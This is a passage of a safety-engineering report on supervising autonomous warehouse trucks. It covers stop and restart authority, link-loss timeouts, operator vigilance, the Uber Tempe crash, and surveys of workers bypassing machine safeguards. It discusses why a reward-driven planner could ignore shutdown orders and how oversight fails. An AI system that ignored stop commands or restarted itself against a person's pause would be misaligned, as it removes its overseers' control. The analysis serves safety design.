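The main argument for this rule is that the truck has better information about its immediate surroundings. If the video reaches the supervisor half a second late, a truck moving at 2 m/s is a metre beyond where she sees it. Fabian and von Stryk display the delay and frame rate in the corner of each camera view so that operators can judge how current the picture is. But even if she knows the delay, she can't see a person who has stepped out since, or one standing behind a rack. The scanner can also react in a fraction of a second, whereas she needed several seconds in the earlier example.

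The argument against the rule is that scanners make mistakes too. For example, a strip of torn plastic wrapping might hang in front of a truck that has stopped across a fire exit. The supervisor can see on camera that nobody is there, but the truck will not move. Someone must walk over and remove the plastic or drive the truck away by hand, and the delay could matter during a fire.

As a limited exception, the Wilpinjong mine lets an operator manually override a proximity stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer that has crossed the boundary around the excavator. The time limit prevents anyone from forgetting to switch the protection back on, but for those 30 seconds people depend on the operator's judgement. A mistaken override can crush someone, whereas a mistaken refusal usually just causes a delay. For the trucks, the better exception is manual mode, in which a person stands beside the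 truck and moves it slowly while holding down a control.

The case for letting a machine overrule a person is much weaker for orders to stop than for orders to move. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can express the rule that a machine must never disobey a shutdown command. If a planner earned one point per delivery and lost 1,000 for ignoring a stop, it would still score higher by ignoring the stop if that allowed 1,001 more deliveries. A larger penalty would only raise the number of deliveries needed. The designer therefore has to give the stop absolute priority over every other goal. On the trucks, the separate safety logic gives it that priority.

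Herrmann suggests a different kind of overruling, in which the system ends a person's intervention because it might become dangerous. For the trucks, this is acceptable if it leads to a stop, such as halting a truck that the fitter is about to drive off a loading dock. But if someone has paused a truck, the system must not restart it, even if it classifies the pause as dangerous, because it may have no information about why the person paused the truck.

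### Losing the link

The supervisor sends orders over the warehouse's radio network, which can fail. Fabian and von Stryk warn that their on-screen emergency stop is only for non-critical situations, because its signal goes over the ordinary network and may not arrive. The physical stop buttons on their robots work independently of the software.

A periodic validation signal makes a remote stop more dependable. In the warehouse, the control station sends each truck a short message every 0.1 seconds to confirm that the link works. Each valid message restarts a timer on the truck, and the truck stops if the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout. Losing the messages therefore stops the truck, just as losing the scanner's steady signal does. The messages also need sequence numbers, because otherwise a faulty network could keep the truck moving by repeating an old message.

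Annex III requires a validation signal only for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically and immediately if it detects no such signal "within a specified time". It does not set that time. For machines in general, losing or regaining the connection must not create a hazard, and an autonomous mobile machine must not operate without an active supervisory function. An autonomous truck that loses its supervisory function must therefore stop within some period, which the manufacturer has to choose and justify.

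A short timeout stops trucks during harmless gaps in the signal, and a long one leaves a truck moving after the supervisor has lost control of it. Suppose a radio survey of the warehouse finds that each truck's link drops for longer than 0.3 seconds six times an hour, 0.5 seconds twice an hour, 1 second once every five hours, and 2 seconds once every twenty hours.

In the earlier example, a truck travelled about 8.9 m before a remote stop took effect. In the worst case for link loss, the link fails just as the supervisor presses the button. A last validation message reaches the truck 0.3 seconds later, when the stop order should have arrived, and the timer then runs its full length. At 2 m/s, each second of the timeout adds 2 m to the stopping distance.

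| Timeout | False stops per hour among twenty trucks | Worst-case distance for a remote stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 120 | 9.5 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 40 | 9.9 m |
| 1 second | 4 | 10.9 m |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 12.9 m |

Suppose also that the company relies on the supervisor's stop only for hazards she learns of while the truck is at least 12 m away, such as a spill. The 2-second timeout is then too long. The other three are short enough, but if she needs 30 seconds to check and restart each truck, restarts would take up 20 minutes of her time every hour with a 0.5-second timeout and two minutes with a 1-second timeout. The company should choose 1 second. The scanner keeps working throughout, so the longer timeout does not reduce protection for pedestrians the scanner can detect.

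A two-stage response does even better. The truck slows to 1 m/s after 0.3 seconds without a signal and stops if the signal is still missing after 2 seconds. In the worst case it travels about 10.6 m, slightly less than with the 1-second timeout. The fleet has one false stop an hour instead of four, but each truck briefly slows about six times an hour. These numbers depend on the invented radio survey, and a real company would need to repeat its survey whenever it moved racks or filled them with metal goods.

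### Pausing without shutting down

A false stop is a nuisance partly because a full stop can take time to undo. Unlike an emergency stop, Herrmann's milder interventions leave the system active in the background and need no restart procedure, so a paused truck can move off as soon as the supervisor ends the pause. A pause is suitable for letting a group of visitors cross an aisle, but not for freeing a trapped hand, because a single mistaken order could set the truck in motion.

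A supervisor may be more willing to act on a doubt if she can pause the truck with little disruption. But the pause and emergency stop controls should look and feel different, so that nobody presses "pause" in an emergency or believes that a paused truck is safe to climb under.

Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the planning they require, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. A supervisor can unintentionally move from the first level to the sixth. If she holds one truck in a narrow aisle for ten minutes, the traffic controller may send the others through the aisle beside the packing benches, where people are walking. The screen should therefore show her how a pause will affect the rest of the fleet.

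Herrmann also distinguishes an intervention from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Someone who repeatedly needs the same intervention should ask for a reconfiguration. If the supervisor pauses trucks at the same crossing every morning, the company should reroute them or change the timetable so that people are protected even if she forgets.

### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

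A robot can lose its permission to work even when nothing is wrong with it. A cleaner may have booked the aisle, for example, or the supervisor's shift may have ended with no replacement. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. When its permission ends, the robot needs a defined exit state to enter, which someone has approved in advance.

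Exit states need planning because stopping halfway can be harmful. *ARC-2* (2026), a compliance framework for robots, gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. It treats withdrawing permission and physically stopping as separate actions. One of its options is to let the robot first reach a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position.

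When a truck loses permission to use aisle 4, its exit state depends on where it is. If it has not entered the aisle, it waits outside. If it is already in the aisle, it drives out slowly by the nearest end, and the cleaner stays out until the supervisor confirms that the aisle is empty. If it is sliding a pallet onto a bench, it finishes the transfer, lowers its deck and stays where it is. An emergency or protective stop still overrides all of these.

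The robot must also check its permission while it works. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), a simulated excavator lost its permission 2.8 seconds after starting a task. When the system checked permission only at the start, the excavator still deposited 1.23 cubic metres of material in an area that had just closed. With continuous checks, the system detected the closure at its next control step and began a stop, and the excavator needed new permission to resume. The simulation froze the excavator while the software calculated how to stop, so the result does not show how far a real one would have moved during that time.

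Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing robots by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what they do with the approved plan. A test that always withdraws permission between tasks would miss the difficult cases. The company should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit state.

Sometimes the exit is a handover to a person. *ARC-2* requires the authorisation to state what qualifications that person needs, how long the handover may take and what happens if nobody suitable is available. *Physical AI* adds that if the handover could take longer than the robot can safely continue, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

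*ARC-2* leaves open whether withdrawing permission is a safety function that needs a performance level. The definition of a safety function suggests that this depends on how the company uses the withdrawal. A failure is an inconvenience if withdrawal only keeps trucks from working past the end of a shift. But if a cleaner relies on it to keep trucks out of the aisle, a failure increases the risk of harm, so the function needs the same evidence of reliability as the scanner.

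### Who may restart the robot

Almost anyone who suspects danger should be able to stop a robot, but only a few people should be able to restart it, because restarting requires knowing that the danger has gone. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained when operation may resume.

The Machinery Regulation is more specific. Besides the rules on restarting described earlier, it requires extra devices where a machine has several start controls and operators could endanger each other by using them. Within those limits, the warehouse company could divide the authority like this:

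| What stopped the truck | Who may restart it | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in the scanner's field | The truck itself | The field is clear and no other stop is in force |
| A lost link | The truck itself in a closed storage aisle; otherwise the supervisor | The link is steady and the truck has discarded old orders |
| A pause by the supervisor | The supervisor | The reason for the pause has gone |
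| An emergency stop | A person at the truck releases the button, then an authorised operator gives the start order | Nobody is under the truck or pressed against it |
| A collision or a failed scanner | A qualified technician | The technician has inspected and tested the truck |

The supervisor should not be able to clear a stop that protects someone she cannot see. If two fitters are working on one truck, each should put their own padlock on its isolator, so that the first to finish cannot restore power while the other still has an arm inside.

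Even when the right person gives the order, the robot may not be ready to continue. *Physical AI* treats removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task as three separate things. It also distinguishes restarting software from recovering the robot's physical state. After a sudden stop, a truck's computer may reboot without errors while the pallet hangs half off the deck, so someone has to check the load before the truck moves.

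## Whether the operator can notice and act in time

The worked example of a remote stop assumed that the supervisor could understand an alert and press the button in 2.5 seconds. Before pressing it, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide to act. People are weakest at noticing, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

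The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* (2015), written for the directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces, warns that vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a signal, falls the longer a person supervises. The decline starts to show after the first 30 minutes, though the guidance does not give its size. It adds that people react more slowly when the signals that matter are rare, and find them harder to pick out among many harmless ones. Both problems arise in the warehouse, where real dangers are rare and twenty trucks fill the screen with harmless movement.

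Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would miss most brief events. Suppose she looks at each truck for three seconds, once a minute. If a worker stands in a truck's path for five seconds, she will see any of this only if it begins within a particular eight-second stretch of that minute. The chance is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 per cent, and without an alert her success rate cannot be higher. She can, however, catch a lasting problem, such as a pallet that slips and stays tilted, on her next round.

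In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, in *Ironies of Automation*, that automation itself creates this difficulty. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She must watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, using skills she no longer practises. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on Bainbridge for the point that automating part of a task can make the remaining parts harder. The European Commission similarly gives jobs built from "left over tasks" as an example of bad ergonomic design. The truck supervisor has such a job, because the planner handles every ordinary situation and leaves her only those it cannot handle, and she has not followed what led up to them.

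Annex III's principle of avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration is in tension with its requirement for an active supervisory function. The maker must reduce the operator's fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, "taking into account" a list of principles that includes the one on concentration, according to the text reproduced in *1.1.6* by Certifico, a compliance publisher. The maker therefore has to address concentration but may still design a job that requires some.

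The same list requires an interface that suits the operators' foreseeable characteristics, which surely include fading attention. A maker can satisfy both clauses by assuming that the supervisor is not looking at the truck when trouble starts and designing the system to alert her.

### The death in Tempe

The 2018 crash of an Uber test car shows what can happen when a design depends on someone watching. The car was on a public road, unlike a workplace robot, and its operator supervised no other vehicle. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The car, a Volvo, was under the control of an experimental driving system that Uber had installed. The operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

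This timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 71 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
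| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits the woman at about 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

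Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the operator was the only protection left in an emergency like this one. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other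 and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules. According to the NTSB, she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

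They also criticised Uber. It had originally put two people in each car, but cut this to one in the autumn before the crash, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it had caught 18 operators using phones in the eleven months to February 2018. Little in the Tempe operator's record suggested that she was unusually careless. She had finished a training course of at least three weeks, had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and had received an award for her performance.

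About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that it was about to hand back control, and she took over three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert even on a trip when she was barely watching the road. But the system identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the time she had needed for the routine handover, and it could not have alerted her earlier without detecting the danger earlier. When a machine fails to detect a danger, it neither brakes nor alerts its supervisor, so a supervisor who relies on its alerts will miss the danger too.

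Volvo later simulated how its disabled system would have responded. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, probably too late for someone who needed three seconds. The automatic brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, yet they avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model of car at a dummy with a bicycle, the car avoided it or slowed sharply.

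The truck supervisor is in a worse position than the Uber operator in most respects, because she has twenty machines to watch and can see them only through cameras. The trucks do have a working protective stop, which makes them safer but does not help her stay alert. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and it lists evidence of the same complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

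### Understanding what the machine is doing

A supervisor who notices something odd may still misread it. Green used 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms to examine the assumption that people can correct a machine's mistakes. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two American risk-scoring tools, of the kind that advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Some of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that a person keep the discretion to overrule the machine. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can overrule the system, understands it and does not rely on it too heavily.

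Green compared these policies with published research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that most of it counts against all three approaches. People who work with automation fail to act when it raises no alarm, and follow its advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. This automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. People who overruled the machine often made things worse. American judges, for example, regularly detained defendants whom algorithmic tools recommended releasing.

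This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which depends on overseers staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. If training and explicit instructions don't remove that bias, a warning in the manual is unlikely to.

The evidence applies only partly to robots. A judge must predict what a defendant will do, whereas the supervisor can often see on camera whether someone is in the way. A mistaken stop also does little harm, so she doesn't need fine judgement to order one. Restarting a robot is more like Green's cases. If the system reports that an aisle is clear and recommends sending the truck on, a supervisor who approves out of habit could hurt someone, and her approval adds almost no protection.

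Green's second criticism is that oversight rules create a false sense of security and shift blame from the organisation to the person at the screen. Uber could point to its operator even though it had removed her colleague and the car's emergency braking. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then to win public approval. Public approval is an unrealistic requirement for warehouse trucks, but the demand for evidence is fair. A company that names its supervisor as a protective measure should first have tested whether she can supervise twenty trucks.

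### Deciding to stop, and pressing the button

An operator who sees a problem clearly can still hesitate too long before acting. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) reports on five three-day workshops in which dancers improvised in contact with robot arms. One dancer moved an arm by hand, and a second arm beside another dancer copied its movements. Each arm had its own operator, who watched it closely with a hand near the stop button.

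In one session the robot arm swung down and touched a dancer's back. The stop operator was visibly distressed but did not press the button. She thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and asked afterwards, "should I make the decision to shut it down?" In another session, the team played a recorded movement on the wrong robot arm while a dancer was resting against cushions with their prostheses removed. Over about ten seconds the dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the stop operator, and the person at the computer stood up, but nobody spoke. Then the robot arm turned towards the dancer's legs. The stop operator pressed the button about two seconds later, when the robot arm was close to the dancer's thigh.

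The operator was not sure that she had pressed the stop button properly. She had also worried about spoiling the session if she stopped the robot without good cause. Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practise beforehand to learn how the button feels.

The study is small and artistic, and its episodes were chosen to illustrate its themes, so it cannot show how often people hesitate. But each operator had far better conditions than the supervisor, with one robot to watch, in the same room, and no other task, and one of them still let a contact pass. Packers and fitters may hesitate in the same way when a colleague works close to a truck and appears to know what they are doing. A company can make the decision easier by setting a rule in advance, such as "stop the truck whenever anyone is within a metre of it and it is moving", so that the supervisor does not have to guess what the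 colleague intends.

People may also fail to press a stop button when the danger is clear and the button is obvious. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Two riders had briefly pulled at him, so at least some were willing to help. They may not have thought they were allowed to stop the escalator, or may not have thought of the button. The trucks also have stop buttons, and a visitor or a new packer could just as easily try to pull a trapped colleague free while the motor is still pushing.

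### One person and several robots

When robots call for help, their supervisor no longer has to watch them all the time. The ten-person test mentioned earlier, from *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), also compared constant watching with waiting for a call. Each participant supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings over pegs. In one arrangement, participants watched all three and decided for themselves when to step in. In the others, the robots called for help, and participants played the memory game in between. Each run lasted 350 steps, and at each step a person could steer one robot by one action.

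| Arrangement | Interventions | Tasks completed | Share of steps spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 5.1 | 57% |
| Robots ask (SafeDAgger) | 22.1 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Robots ask (LazyDAgger) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 63% |
| Robots ask (ThriftyDAgger) | 7.9 | 9.2 | 51% |

People who only watched three robots completed little more than half as many tasks as people who played a game until ThriftyDAgger requested their help. But such requests are useful only if they are well chosen. SafeDAgger requested help more than twice as often as the other systems, and its users completed the fewest tasks of all.

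The figures in the last column also limit how many robots one person can help. With ThriftyDAgger, three robots took up 51 per cent of the participants' steps, or about 17 per cent each. At that rate, six robots would need more than all of one person's time. A supervisor of twenty robots can spend at most 5 per cent of her time on each, or three minutes an hour, with no slack.

A supervisor needs slack because calls arrive at random and sometimes coincide. Hoque and colleagues measure a supervisor's burden as the number of switches to human control multiplied by the time each one takes, including the time lost in switching. Suppose each call from a truck takes the supervisor 30 seconds in all, and she answers calls in the order they arrive. Standard queueing theory then gives the average wait before she starts on a call.

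| Calls per truck per hour | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 7.5 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 75 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from four calls an hour to five adds a quarter to the supervisor's work but more than doubles the wait. A company will miss this if it judges the ratio of trucks to supervisors by whether she seems to be coping on an average day. It should count the calls on a bad day, such as when new racking weakens the radio signal and confuses the trucks' navigation.

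Hoque and colleagues' experiment is limited as evidence about safety because the participants were aged 18 to 37, the runs were short, and a simulated robot that waits for help endangers nobody. Another problem is that ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds for requesting help to match how often users say they are willing to give it. With a budget of 1 per cent, a robot requests help when its estimate of risk or unfamiliarity is higher than in 99 per cent of the situations it has met before. The thresholds therefore reflect how busy people are, not how much danger is acceptable. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available. That is sensible for threading rings, but a truck that followed the same rule would accept more risk before requesting help whenever the warehouse was short of staff.

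### Is 2.5 seconds realistic?

The accident report and the dance study give a few response times for checking the assumption, but none comes from someone supervising a fleet remotely.

| Person | Conditions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uber operator at the crash | At the wheel, looks up and sees the woman | About 1 second to start steering |
| Stop operator beside the robot arm | One robot, hand near the button, already uneasy | About 2 seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer |
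| Uber operator earlier in the trip | At the wheel, audible alert, routine handover | 3 seconds |

A supervisor who is looking at the right truck with her hand near the button could probably respond within 2.5 seconds. That is optimistic for someone who has to turn from another truck, find the right camera view and work out what it shows. If she takes three seconds, as the Uber operator did, the truck travels one more metre before it stops.

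An average response time can hide much longer delays. Suppose the company measures 100 responses and finds that 90 took 2 seconds, while the other ten took 7 seconds because the operator was busy with another truck. The average is 2.5 seconds, but in those ten cases a truck at full speed needs about 17.9 m to stop instead of 8.9 m. The company relies on the remote stop only for hazards at least 12 m ahead, which gives her about four seconds after the alert appears, provided the radio link holds. The stop would therefore come too late one time in ten, even though the average matches the company's assumption. A safety argument should state the share of responses that arrive within the limit.

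### Designing for a supervisor who is not watching

The most useful change is to have the truck stop first and call afterwards. If a truck detects that its load has shifted, it halts by itself and then sends the alert. With this change, a 30-second wait for the supervisor delays a delivery, but her response time hardly matters for safety unless the truck has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as across a fire exit. The truck can do this only for problems it can detect. The maker could help it detect more by adding simple sensors that do not depend on the main navigation system, such as a switch under the pallet or a tilt gauge. Each new sensor, however, adds false alarms to the queue of calls.

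The alert should then present one decision. "Truck 12: load tilted, stopped in aisle 4. Keep stopped and send a fitter?" is better than a flashing icon and a page of fault codes. The European Commission recommends alarms that reach more than one sense, so the message could come with a distinctive sound. It also warns against overloading the operator with signals that need no response, so routine events such as a truck pausing for a pedestrian should stay off her screen. For restarts, the safer option should take the least effort, given what Green reports about people approving a machine's suggestions.

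Shorter monitoring periods also help. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Two hours is still four times the half-hour after which the Commission expects vigilance to decline. In a warehouse, two trained people could swap between the screen and floor work every 30 minutes, which would also fit the Commission's advice to alternate mental and physical tasks. A gaze camera is less useful there, because a supervisor can face twenty images without taking in any of them.

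Drills should cover the rules and have everyone who may need a stop button press one on a moving truck. They should feel how far the button travels and hear the brakes engage, so that they can tell in an emergency whether it has worked. Packers should also practise stopping a truck while a colleague stands close to it and seems unconcerned.

The company needs to test the supervisor's response time separately. It can send unannounced test alerts during normal shifts, using a truck in an empty aisle, and record how long she takes to respond. If she responds within four seconds 59 times in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident that she does so at least 95 per cent of the time, because someone with a lower true success rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). At five tests a shift, this takes twelve shifts. The tests must include the last hour of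 the shift and the busiest days, and the company has to repeat them if it adds trucks or changes the screen.

Test alerts may also improve the performance they measure. According to the European Commission, people detect signals better when the signals are more frequent and when they are told how well they are doing. Too many tests could worsen performance if the operator starts to assume that every alert is a drill, so each test should look exactly like a real alert and require the same response. If she keeps missing the limit, the company should give her fewer trucks or stop relying on her for that hazard, because telling her to concentrate harder would repeat Uber's mistake.

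## Foreseeable misuse by operators and the measures against it

People who work around machines often break the rules, usually to save time or to get a job done at all. If a packer takes a short cut through the truck aisles, for example, even an alert supervisor with a fast radio link can do little to protect them. European law requires manufacturers to expect this kind of behaviour and design for it.

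### What counts as misuse, and who must act

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of ISO 12100, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The 2010 edition has the same definition. The draft failed a vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a newer draft, which is open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

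Annex III of the European Union's regulation requires the maker to consider foreseeable misuse both when designing the machine and when writing the instructions. If an abnormal use would create a risk, the design must prevent that use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur. A packer who ignores a "no entry" sign to avoid a one-minute detour is breaking a company rule, but the maker must still allow for this because it is predictable.

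Other kinds of behaviour can lead to the same collision but place the duty to act on different people.

| Behaviour | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The supervisor restarts truck 12 instead of truck 21 | The maker, because foreseeable errors in operation must not create a hazard |
| Foreseeable misuse | A packer cuts through an aisle to save time | The maker through design, then the employer |
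| Reckless use | Two workers race trucks in manual mode for a bet | Mainly the employer, through supervision and discipline |
| Attack by an outsider | A stranger breaks into the network and starts stopped trucks | The maker, whose controls must withstand foreseeable attacks, and the employer, who controls access |

The manufacturer has to deal with both error and misuse, but they need different remedies. The supervisor gained nothing by choosing the wrong truck, so a clearer screen will help her but a change of incentives will not. The packer will probably take the short cut again because she gained something from it.

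The line between misuse and recklessness is more open to dispute, because a maker who calls an act reckless can leave the employer to prevent it. Motive helps to distinguish them, since makers can predict that people will break rules to work faster, more comfortably or without interruption, whereas a prank is harder to foresee. But if workers in several warehouses have ridden on the trucks for fun, the maker can no longer treat this as unforeseeable.

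ISO's draft treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger for a hazardous event, not as a new hazard. A truck hits with the same force whether an attacker or a hurried fitter sent it down the aisle, and a scanner that works independently of the network protects people in both cases.

### What designers should expect people to do

ISO's draft gives designers a list of behaviours to consider. Applied to the trucks, it might look like this:

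- loss of control: a fitter steering a truck by hand lets it run down a ramp
- reflex action when something goes wrong: a packer grabs at a falling carton and puts an arm in front of the truck
- poor concentration, stress or carelessness: someone walks into an aisle while reading a delivery note
- the "path of least resistance": a cleaner enters without asking because asking takes longer than the job
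- pressure to keep the machine running: a shift leader sends a truck out with a scanner that keeps reporting faults
- the behaviour of particular groups: a child on a family visit runs after a truck
- inadvertent acts by untrained people: a temporary worker switches off a safety function without realising it

The list includes both misuse and plain error. The cleaner and the shift leader have reasons for what they do, and the company or the manufacturer can remove those reasons. The packer moves her arm by reflex, which persuasion can't prevent, so she needs a protective measure that works whatever she does.

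### How common tampering is

German accident insurers have twice asked safety experts how often people disable machine safeguards. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) drew on 940 questionnaires. The experts estimated that 14 per cent of protective devices in metalworking were permanently disabled and another 23 per cent temporarily.

The newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (February 2024), collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022, mostly from safety professionals in many industries. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 10 per cent permanently and 17.2 per cent only for certain tasks.

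The difference between 37 and 27 per cent does not prove that tampering has declined. The older figure is a share of protective devices in one industry, while the newer one is a share of machines across all industries, although a press release on DGUV's website describes the 2006 figure as a share of machines too. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the older study, the newer estimate is 39.6 per cent. However, 57 per cent of respondents to the newer survey believed that tampering had become rarer over ten years. Both surveys collected estimates, and the newer one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so it may have attracted those who already saw tampering as a problem.

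The reasons for tampering are clearer than the totals. In the newer survey, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52 per cent named setting up and 51 per cent repair. Workers usually need to watch the machine move during these tasks, and many machines have no safe mode for that. For the 2006 study, inspectors also analysed 202 cases and found that some machines were impossible to use in certain modes without tampering. They also found operators who rated the resulting danger well below the inspectors' estimates. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that the problem is also widespread on recent machines.

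Half of the respondents to DGUV's survey reported a case in which a superior knew about tampering with a safeguard. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. In those workplaces, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 17.9 per cent elsewhere. This is only a correlation, as a factory with many machines that are awkward to use might well have both more tampering and more managers who tolerate it. One in five respondents had seen a machine maker's own staff defeat a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine.

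The injury figures are weaker. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany attributed to defeated safeguards. An earlier German estimate for 2008 gave more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths, so the later figure may repeat it. None of these sources gives a figure for people hurt after entering a robot's working area. Robert Williams and Kenji Urada both died while dealing with a machine that needed attention, which fits the pattern in the surveys, but two deaths are too few to calculate a rate. ISO's draft warns designers not to take a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk, and this applies especially to new kinds of robot.

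### A method for analysing misuse

The maker can work through foreseeable misuse in five steps, and the company can repeat them for its own building:

1. List every task that brings someone near the trucks. ISO's draft names fifteen kinds, including clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop and cleaning. Add people with no task there, such as visitors.
2. For each task, ask what each person gains by departing from the rules.
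3. Estimate how often this will happen and how badly it could end.
4. Choose a measure, trying first to remove the gain.
5. Record why the measure is enough, so that the safety case can use the reasoning.

A standard already exists for the second and fourth steps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 14119, covers interlocking devices, which keep a machine from running while, for example, a gate is open. One clause covers designing machines so that people have less motivation to defeat these devices. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, summarises the sequence. The designer first assesses the motivation, then removes or reduces it through better design or an extra operating mode, and then makes tampering harder.

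The assessment is a free web application from the research institute of the German accident insurers, and DGUV's poster *MaSeM* describes it. Someone who knows the machine lists its operating modes, its protective devices and the tasks people do in the protected area. For each task, they enter the benefits of working without the protective device, such as higher output or a better view. On the poster, the grades for each benefit are none (0), minor (+) and substantial (++).

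The table applies the same grading to the trucks. The method deals with protective devices, but the table also uses it for a rule and an alert.

| Protection | Task | What a person gains without it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Normal delivery | Nothing | 0 |
| Scanner | Moving a truck away from a wall | The truck moves at all | ++ |
| Permission to enter an aisle | An hour of planned cleaning | A few minutes | + |
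| Permission to enter an aisle | Picking up a fallen carton | Four minutes on a 20-second job | ++ |
| Audible alerts | Supervising twenty trucks | Quiet, and ten minutes an hour | ++ |

The scanner's two grades show why the assessor has to assess each task separately. Maintenance mode already allows the fitter to move the truck away from the wall.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) points out that a designer's assessment cannot show whether people will actually tamper with safeguards, because that also depends on things a designer rarely knows, such as stress and company culture. The study tested a second tool, for machines already in use, which lists 72 possible incentives for bypassing safeguards, grouped under ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour and corporate climate. Safety staff at four plants in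 Quebec applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines and found bypassed safeguards in 20 activities, mostly for productivity reasons. They chose many of the machines because they knew of a problem, so this is not a typical rate. The study recommends involving operators, since a safety officer who never runs the machine may misjudge what operators gain from bypassing a safeguard.

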